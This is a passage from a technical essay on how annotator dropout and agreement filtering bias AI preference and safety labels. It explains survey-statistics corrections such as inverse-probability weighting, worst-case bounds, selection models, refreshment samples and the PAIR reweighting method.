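| Explained by recorded traits | People whose first labels opposed refusals quit sooner, but their later changes of mind play no part | The first labels |
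| Nonignorable | People turn against the guidelines after their last label and quit because of it | New data, or an assumption about the leavers |

Researchers can't tell whether dropout is nonignorable from the stayers' answers and the records alone, because they would need the missing answers to check. The test that Fitzgerald and colleagues used can show that leavers already differed from stayers at the start, but it can't rule out that leavers changed afterwards.

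### Why the dropout rate is a poor guide to bias

Write p for a person's retention probability and y for her answer. The expected average among the stayers is the mean of p × y divided by the mean of p, since people count in proportion to their chance of still being there. Subtracting the true mean of y gives

bias = covariance of p and y / mean of p.

The covariance is negative if people with high values of y tend to leave, and zero if p and y are unrelated.

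In the earlier example, 30% of annotators hold a minority view, and monthly exit rates of 10% and 5% leave 28% of them and 54% of the majority after a year. Let y be 1 for the minority and 0 for everyone else, so that its mean is the minority's share. With unrounded retention rates, the mean of p is 0.463, and the covariance is

0.3 × 0.7 × (0.282 − 0.540) = −0.054.

The bias is −0.054/0.463, or about −12 points, so the minority appears to be 18% of the population instead of 30%.

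The size of the loss appears only in the denominator. If 54% of annotators had left at random, the covariance and the bias would both be zero. If only 10% had left, all from the minority, the minority's share would have fallen to 22%. Because y differs from question to question, the same departures can badly distort the average for one question without affecting the average for another.

In *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*, Groves and Peytcheva (2008) collected 59 studies that had measured the bias from people not responding, and found that a survey's nonresponse rate alone was a weak predictor of that bias. The bias varied a great deal between questions in the same survey. Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalyzed the data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* and found important differences between surveys too. They also argue from theory that raising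 response rates can reduce bias on average.

However, a project can raise its retention rate in a way that makes the bias worse. Suppose the developer in the example pays a bonus that appeals only to the majority, and the majority's retention rises from 54% to 75%. Overall retention rises from 46% to 61%, but the minority's share of the remaining annotators falls to 14%. If the developer reported only overall retention, readers would see the improvement but not the added bias.

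### Weighting the people who stay

If recorded traits explain dropout, inverse-probability weighting can correct for it. The researchers estimate each person's retention probability from the records, then weight each stayer by the inverse of that probability. In the example, a minority annotator who stays counts as 1/0.282 ≈ 3.5 people, and a majority annotator who stays counts as 1/0.540 ≈ 1.9.

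Of every 100 annotators hired, about 8.5 from the minority and 37.8 from the majority remain. The weights add up to 30 for the minority and 70 for the majority, which restores the original balance. The developer can use these weights to estimate how the full original group would have labeled items introduced after some annotators left.

The cost is some precision, because a few people now have more influence than others. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted people who would give an average of about the same precision:

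effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights.

After weighting, the 46 people who remain have an effective sample size of about 42, which is a small loss for removing a 12-point bias. The loss is much larger with the strict agreement filter in the first worked example, which kept 88% of the majority and 12% of the minority, or about 650 of every 1,000 people. Weighting them back to the original balance gives an effective sample size of only about 300, because 35 people from the minority have to represent the original 300.

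Weighting fails if the records don't contain the trait that made people leave. Suppose the developer knows its annotators' ages but not their views, and the minority view is equally common at every age. Weighting by age would then leave the minority at 18%. This is a realistic worry for safety labels, since recorded traits explained very little of the variation in the PluriHarms ratings.

Weighting also fails if nobody with a certain view remains. Their retention probability is then zero, so its inverse is undefined, and no weight can recover a view that none of the remaining people holds. Even if some minority annotators stay, weighting assumes that they answer like those who left. If only the mildest dissenters stay, weighting restores the minority's numbers but understates how strongly it disagrees.

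### Bounds that assume nothing about the leavers

Researchers who don't trust any such assumption can calculate worst-case bounds. If the developer in the example had kept no early labels, it would know only how the remaining 46 of every 100 annotators answer. The minority view's true share would be 8.5% if none of the 54 leavers held it and 62% if all of them did. The data are compatible with anything in between.

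Such wide bounds are too imprecise for choosing a training target, but they show how much of a more precise estimate comes from assumptions. A little more information can make them much narrower. Suppose the developer kept everyone's first labels, which show that 30% held the minority view when they were hired. If the developer also assumes that the stayers' views haven't changed and that no more than 10% of the leavers have changed theirs since being hired, the minority's share must lie between about 25% and 35%. This reduces the range from 54 points to about 11 without contacting any leavers.

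### Selection models

A selection model tries to correct for nonignorable dropout by modeling answers and participation together. One equation predicts a person's answer from her traits, and another predicts her reluctance to take part. Her traits leave part of each unexplained, and ρ is the correlation between those two parts. If ρ is zero, weighting by traits is enough. Otherwise, the missing people would have answered differently from participants with the same traits.

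ρ is hard to estimate without the missing answers. Lafférs, Mintal and Sutóris (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, use differences among the people who did respond. If reluctant respondents give different answers from eager ones, their model assumes the trend continues among people who didn't respond. They tried this on about 3,000 respondents to the 2024 American National Election Study, taking a low rating of the interview as a sign of reluctance and assuming that 65% of the people approached had not responded.

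For life satisfaction, ρ was 0.47, and the correction raised the share of people who were only slightly satisfied or not satisfied at all from 11% to 31%. The 11% was calculated with the survey's ordinary weights, so those weights had not removed the bias. For views on the death penalty and the importance of abortion, however, ρ was indistinguishable from zero and the correction barely changed the figures.

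The life satisfaction result depends heavily on what the interview rating measures. Someone who is unhappy with her life may give everything a low rating, including an interview she was willing to do. The model would then count her low rating as reluctance, which would wrongly lower its estimate of life satisfaction among the millions who didn't take part. Lafférs and colleagues present the result as an illustration of how sensitive such estimates are and say it needs further investigation.

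A developer could build a similar model from the number of reminders an annotator needed or a decline in her weekly hours. The near-zero results for the death penalty and abortion are mildly encouraging because people differ sharply on these moral questions. But the results concern people who declined an interview, which is a different decision from quitting a job that requires months of judgments on such questions.

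### Following up the leavers

Researchers can interview people who left a survey instead of modeling them. Until 1991, the PSID rarely tried to recontact people who had refused an interview or whom it had lost track of. It changed this policy in 1992, and the number of people who returned rose from 138 in 1991 to 1,741 in 1994. Since 1993, the PSID has tried to contact families again in the wave after they miss one, and it stops only if they miss two in a row.

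Even a small follow-up can help if the researchers choose the leavers at random. Suppose the developer in the example picks ten of the 54 leavers this way, pays them to label some current items, and finds that four hold the minority view. The estimate for everyone hired is then 8.5 + 0.4 × 54, or about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly 16 points. That is still imprecise, but clearly narrower than a range of 8.5% to 62%.

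The calculation assumes that all ten agree to take part. In the PSID's 2023 wave, 94% of the families interviewed in the previous wave responded, compared with 41% of those that had missed it. The people who come back may also differ from those who don't. The large recontact effort of 1993 and 1994 covered only people who shared an original family with someone still in the study, so it excluded families that had dropped out entirely. The equivalent mistake with annotators would be to follow up only those who left on good terms.

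### Refreshment samples

Researchers can also draw a refreshment sample, a new random sample of the population at a later date. Since its members haven't had the chance to drop out, their answers show what the original sample would look like now if nobody had left. The PSID added about 500 immigrant families in 1997 and 615 in 2017, but only to represent people who arrived in the country after the study began.

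A refreshment sample gives the current balance of opinion directly, but not how individuals have changed, because it questions each new person only once. Franguridi and colleagues combine it with the panel to recover both. Suppose a project hires 1,000 annotators, of whom 700 initially hold the majority view and 300 the minority view. Over a year, 10% of each camp switches sides. The project then keeps 60% of those who now hold the majority view but only 30% of those who now hold the minority view:

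| First view | Current view | Everyone hired | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 630 | 378 |
| Majority | Minority | 70 | 21 |
| Minority | Majority | 30 | 18 |
| Minority | Minority | 270 | 81 |

Now 34% of the people hired hold the minority view, but only 20% of those still working do. This dropout is nonignorable because it depends on views that the leavers never recorded. Weighting by the first labels raises the 20% to 28%, which is still below the 34% among everyone hired.

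Looking only at the stayers also makes it seem that people mostly move toward the majority view. Among stayers, 18% of the original minority have joined the majority, while only 5% of the original majority have moved to the minority. The true rate is 10% in both directions. A developer could easily conclude that experience on the job leads dissenters to adopt the majority's view, when the difference arises because people who moved away from that view have quit.

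The remedy is an algorithm called raking. It starts with the stayers' table and scales the rows so that the first views add up to 700 and 300, as they did for everyone hired. It then scales the columns so that the current views add up to 660 and 340, as a large refreshment sample would show. This changes the row totals slightly, so the algorithm repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match. In this example it recovers all four numbers in the "everyone hired" column.

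Raking works here because a person's first view and current view separately affect her chance of staying. It would fail if switching views, in either direction, itself made people leave. When Franguridi and colleagues simulated a panel that lost about 30% of its members, the true covariance between two waves was 0.40, but ignoring the dropout gave an estimate of about 0.29. Their method gave about 0.38 with a total sample of 1,000.

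Their test on real data is less tidy. They used the Understanding America Study, an internet panel that lost 904 of its 4,207 respondents (21.5%) between two waves. The share of people with depression was 45 percentage points higher in the refreshment sample than among the respondents who stayed, and the share with a college degree was 42 points lower. Losing 21.5% of a sample can change a share by at most 21.5 points, even if everyone who leaves has the same trait. At least 20 points of each gap must therefore have another cause, such as differences in recruitment or in how the survey recorded the trait. Raking would adjust for the whole gap as if dropout had caused it. An annotation project that recruited its new annotators through a different vendor would run the same risk.

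Taking part in a survey can also change people's answers, which survey researchers call panel conditioning. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume this doesn't happen. It could easily have happened to BeaverTails annotators, who may have learned which labels the researchers would accept. In the earlier example, where 18% of the stayers but 30% of a fresh sample hold the minority view, the minority may have left faster. But the data would look the same if both groups had left at equal rates and 39% of the remaining minority had switched to the majority's answer.

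*Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) shows how hard it can be to separate selective dropout from changes in people's answers. In one of its examples, half the panel leaves at random and nobody's answers change. But the stayers' answers and the refreshment sample can't rule out a uniform shift in answers of up to about half a standard deviation in either direction, because selective dropout could have hidden it.

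### Applying the methods to annotators

Annotation projects have an advantage here because everyone who starts work leaves some labels behind. Suppose 30% of the original annotators held the minority view and 18% of the current ones do. The developer can check how those current annotators answered in their first week. If 18% of them held the minority view then, the dissenters have left. If 30% did, the dissenters stayed but changed their labels. The developer can also compare the first labels of leavers and stayers, as Fitzgerald and colleagues did with earnings.

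However, that comparison is unreliable for small teams, whereas the PSID began with more than 18,000 people. In the monthly example, 40% of the leavers and 18% of the stayers belong to the minority. A standard test on 100 annotators would detect this difference about two times in three. With 40 annotators, roughly the size of the InstructGPT team, it would do so about one time in three. Finding no significant difference in a team that small is therefore weak evidence that dropout is unbiased.

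The PSID also started from a probability sample, in which the researchers know each family's chance of selection, so correcting for dropout makes the sample represent the US population again. Annotators apply for the job, and nobody knows how likely any member of the public was to apply. If a hiring test has already cut the minority's share from 30% to 5%, even perfect attrition weights will restore it only to 5%.

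AI developers remove annotators for their answers, which survey researchers almost never do. This makes the problem easier in one respect, because a developer who dismisses everyone below an agreement cutoff knows exactly why they left. But those annotators had no chance of being kept, so weighting the remaining ones can't make up for their absence. The PSID, by contrast, kept 43% of the families from the low-income survey when it reduced its sample in 1997, so it could still represent that group.

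A developer could copy this by keeping a random tenth of the annotators who fail the cutoff and counting each as ten people. Some would be spammers, so adding their labels directly to the training data would be unwise. But their labels on contested items, together with checks on whether they read carefully, would show what kind of people the cutoff removes, evidence the developer would lose by dismissing them all.

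## PAIR: weighting annotators to match a population

Survey statisticians have begun to adapt their weighting methods to AI training data. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies labels from underrepresented annotators until the data matches the target population. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for people lost from a known starting group, but PAIR needs only the population's makeup, so in principle it can also correct for people who never applied.

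### Copying labels

The developer first sorts annotators into groups by traits such as age or education. Each group gets a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators.

Suppose the population is half type A and half type B, but six A and three B annotators label a post. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so the developer can multiply both by 4/3 to get 1 and 2. PAIR then keeps the A labels unchanged and adds one copy of each B label.

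If one of the six A annotators and two of the three B annotators call the post offensive, the raw share is 3/9, or 33%. After copying, it is 5/12, or 42%, which is the simple average of the two groups' rates. The copies add no information. The 12 labels have an effective sample size of 8, slightly below the nine people who answered.

Rounding to whole copies can erase small corrections. The weights that would restore the balance of men and women in DICES-350, 1.30 and 1.09, both round to 1, so PAIR would copy nothing. Multiplying them by ten first gives 13 and 11, but makes the dataset about 12 times as large. Eckman and colleagues mention a simpler alternative: using the weights directly in training, so that a label with a weight of 1.3 counts 1.3 times as much in the loss.

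### A test with simulated annotators

The tweets for the experiment came from *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), in which 917 US crowd workers labeled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, with 15 judgments per tweet. Eckman and colleagues drew 12 of the 15 judgments for each tweet and calculated the share that rated it offensive. They then invented a population in which type A people's probability of calling a tweet offensive is 5 to 30 percentage points below that share, and type B people's is above it by the same amount. With an offset of 20 points, if 60% of the real annotators found a tweet offensive, 40% of type A people and 80% of type B people do.

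The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on four versions of the data. One had six A and six B labels per tweet, matching the population. Two were unbalanced, with six A and three B labels or nine A and three B. The fourth was the six-to-three version after PAIR had copied the B labels.

The main outcome was calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match real frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives many tweets a 70% chance of an "offensive" label, about 70% of the labels on those tweets are "offensive". Eckman and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's probability for each tweet and the share of the original annotators who chose the label. If the model predicts 60% and 30% for two tweets whose actual shares are 50% and 40%, the average gap is 10 percentage points.

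For offensive language, the models trained on unbalanced data were worse calibrated than the model trained on balanced data, and the gap grew with the offset. This is expected because, away from 0% and 100%, the share of "offensive" labels is too low by a third of the offset in the six-to-three data and by half of it in the nine-to-three data. At the largest offset, those errors are 10 and 15 points. After PAIR, calibration stayed close to that of the model trained on balanced data.

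The F1 score, which measures the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, barely differed between the four versions. Predicting 70% instead of 80% doesn't change the yes-or-no answer. Exaggerated consensus is the same kind of error. In the two-camps example, filtering raises the winning reply's predicted support from 70% to 95% without changing which reply wins. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the right reply could miss this error.

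The results for hate speech were weaker. The balanced data should have produced the best-calibrated model, but at offsets of 10 to 20 points all the other models did better, and PAIR brought no improvement. Eckman and colleagues suspect that the label was too rare, at 16.7% of judgments.

Their measure may also have favored the unbalanced data, because it compares predictions with the original annotators' answers, not the simulated population's. For example, if none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and the offset is 20 points, A annotators still never call it hateful but B annotators do 20% of the time, so the population's share is 10%. The measure treats 0% as correct, which favors the unbalanced datasets because they contain only 5% or 7%. This can't explain why the PAIR data also beat the balanced data, since both should contain 10%. That result may be chance, because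 the researchers generated each dataset only once.

PAIR improved calibration for both labels on tweets that had split the original annotators between 40–60 and 60–40, where this problem doesn't arise. This is encouraging, since contested items most need correcting. But the simulated annotators differed only by type, and PAIR weighted them by that same type. The experiment shows that a trained model follows reweighted labels, but it doesn't show whether a developer can find the right groups among real people.

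Eckman and colleagues recommend four steps:

1. Use social science research to find traits that affect both who takes part in annotation and how they label.
2. Collect those traits from the annotators, and find the same information about the population in a census or a good survey.
3. Calculate weights that make the annotators match the population.
4. Use the weights in training.

The first step is the hardest. If a trait affects who takes part but not how they label, weighting by it changes only the precision of the averages.

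### How far demographics predict labels

Demographics usually predict labels poorly. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) analyzed ten datasets of subjective labels for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Annotators' recorded traits, which in some datasets included attitudes and habits, explained at most 10.6% of the variance in the labels. In a US election survey, similar traits explained 72% of the variance in presidential votes.

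The 10.6% figure somewhat understates the role of traits, because much of the variance comes from differences between the texts. Among labels for the same text, Hu and Collier's figures imply that traits explain roughly 1–15% of the variance, depending on the dataset, which still leaves most disagreement unexplained.

A study of models that predict individual annotators' labels found a similar result. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) added layers for gender, age, education and sexual orientation to a model that had already learned from each annotator's own labels. The layers did not significantly improve its predictions, and worked no better than layers for randomly assigned groups. The title refers to the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from their group's average.

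But even if age matters, it could be redundant once someone's past labels are known. A later study, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), is more relevant to weighting, which uses some members of a group to represent others whose labels are missing. It trained models on five datasets, including DICES-350, and tested them on annotators they had never seen. Adding age, gender, race and education barely improved predictions over using the text alone. For annotators the models had seen, these traits helped mainly when a person's combination of them was unique and so identified that person.

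Annotators' traits can still affect average ratings. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance in sexism labels, yet annotators from Africa were much less likely to call a tweet sexist. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) collected comparisons of 28 chatbots from 23,404 people in the United States and Britain and weighted the results to match census data. A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those 55 and over. An evaluation that recruited mostly young people would therefore benefit from weighting by age.

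Measuring better traits also helps. In *iNews* (2025), a dataset of emotional reactions to news, the content alone explained 13.1% of the variance in how stirred people felt. Adding a detailed set of personal traits raised this to 28.6%, close to the 31.7% for a model that identified each participant. So the poor results elsewhere are partly due to which traits researchers chose to ask about.

### Weights after filtering and attrition

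Agreement filtering selects people by their judgments, so it removes dissenters from every demographic group. In the two-camps example, the strict cutoff keeps 12% of the minority and 88% of the majority, and the minority's share falls from 30% to 5.5%. Suppose half the population is over 50, and 40% of older people but only 20% of younger people hold the minority view. After the filter, the minority makes up 8.3% of the older annotators and 3.3% of the younger ones. Weighting each age group to half of the data raises the minority's overall share only from 5.5% to 5.8%. Even if every dissenter were over 50, weighting by age would raise it only to 8.5%.

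Statistical checks on the weights won't reveal the failure. *When Edit Localization Amplifies Relative Selection Bias* (2026) gives an example with two equally common types of record, worth 0 and 2, where 10% of the first type and 90% of the second are kept. A model without access to record type gives every record a 50% chance of being kept. That is perfectly calibrated, since half of all records are kept, but the weighted average is 1.8 when the true average is 1.

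A developer could address the cause more directly by weighting people according to their early answers. It could ask applicants to judge a few contested comparisons and not use the answers in hiring or, to correct only for later losses, use everyone's first-week labels. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence for this approach. In its four larger datasets, examples of a person's earlier ratings significantly improved predictions of their other ratings, while demographics helped little except in an opinion poll where political affiliation mattered. For safety ratings from DICES, sorting people into just two groups, based on values inferred from their ratings, preserved 60% of the usable information about them.

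But a few answers identify a person's camp only roughly. Suppose that people side with their own camp on 80% of contested questions, and the developer assigns each person to the camp she sides with most often. It then weights the remaining annotators so that the two assigned groups have the same shares as they did at the start. The table gives the minority's share after weighting, which should be 30%:

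| Basis for the weights | After the strict agreement cutoff | After a year of unequal departures |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 5.5% | 18.3% |
| Age, with the view held by 40% of older and 20% of younger people | 5.8% | 18.7% |
| Age, with all dissenters over 50 | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| One early question | 8.1% | 21.2% |
| Five early questions | 16.0% | 26.3% |
| Eleven early questions | 25.4% | 29.1% |

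Weighting by early answers corrects for attrition quite well in this example, but correcting for a strict filter is much harder. With five questions, the developer assigns only 6% of people to the wrong camp. But the filter leaves 17 majority annotators for each dissenter, so misclassified majority annotators make up just over half of the people the developer counts as dissenters. Weights based on first labels also don't account for people who change their views later and leave because of it.

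Even with perfect knowledge of the camps, a few people would still represent many. After the strict cutoff, PAIR would use each remaining dissenter's labels seven times. Dissenters would then supply 29% of the data, and any carelessness or personal quirk in their labels would also count seven times. Small demographic groups carry the same risk. Of the 5,002 annotators in the 2023 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, 23 were non-binary. The study's baseline model's F1 score for them varied by about 6 points between runs, compared with half a point for men.

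If PAIR's target shares come from early answers, weighting can only restore the mix of views in the group that gave those answers. To match the public, a developer could ask a random sample of the population to judge the same contested comparisons and use their answers as the target shares.

### Trials on preference data

Researchers have weighted preference data to match a population, but by demographics. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, with 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 people. They adopted a lottery with quotas, a method for selecting citizens' assemblies, and set the quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including age, education and religion. They trained one version of their model only on data from the 145 people drawn in a single lottery, and another on data from everyone, with each person weighted by their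 chance of being drawn.

An AI judge, GPT-5.2, then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, and the 145-person model beat it in 61.8%.

The second result is hard to attribute to representation. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted version has the same training objective as the average 145-person panel, so a better demographic mix should have helped both about equally. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the 145-person model went through its smaller dataset about 20 times, while the other two went through theirs twice. When the researchers shortened the 145-person model's training so that the models had changed by similar amounts, it still came first. The researchers may also have drawn a lucky panel.

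The 52.0% is a fairer estimate of the effect of weighting, and that effect is small. Even this gain may not come from demographics, because the weighted version also gave each person equal influence, regardless of how many comparisons they had made, before applying the weights. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the PRISM study's US group. The rest, mostly from Britain and elsewhere, stood in for Americans with the same seven recorded traits, which may be too few to make them good substitutes.

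Weights can also come from participation records. In *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation*, Ueda, Takeuchi and Kashima (2023) gave less weight to answers from workers who were more likely to answer a given item. In a language task where busy workers tended to be less accurate, this raised the accuracy of majority voting with two labels per item from 77% to 81%. It made results worse in simulations where busy workers were at least as accurate as others. The method assumes that each item has one correct answer, so it has not been tested on sincere disagreement. For preference data, it could at least limit the influence of a few prolific workers like those who labeled data for WebGPT.

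No published study appears to have used screening answers or first-week labels to weight preference data for lost annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes weights based on annotators' own labels, but to discount inconsistent annotators rather than to correct for dropout. The closest attempt is *Exploring Indicators of Developers' Sentiment Perceptions in Student Software Projects* (2026), in which 81 students labeled the tone of 30 programmers' comments in up to four rounds, and only 33 took part more than once. The researchers tested whether negative labels in a student's first round predicted dropout, and calculated inverse-probability weights. They left the weights out of their main analysis because the weights were moderate and the predictors had no clear association with staying, though with so few students they could have detected only a large difference.

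PRISM would allow a better trial because it has original ratings even for participants who didn't return for the follow-up. Researchers could build weights from half of those ratings, then use the other half to check whether the returning participants' weighted average rating of each chatbot matches the full group's average.
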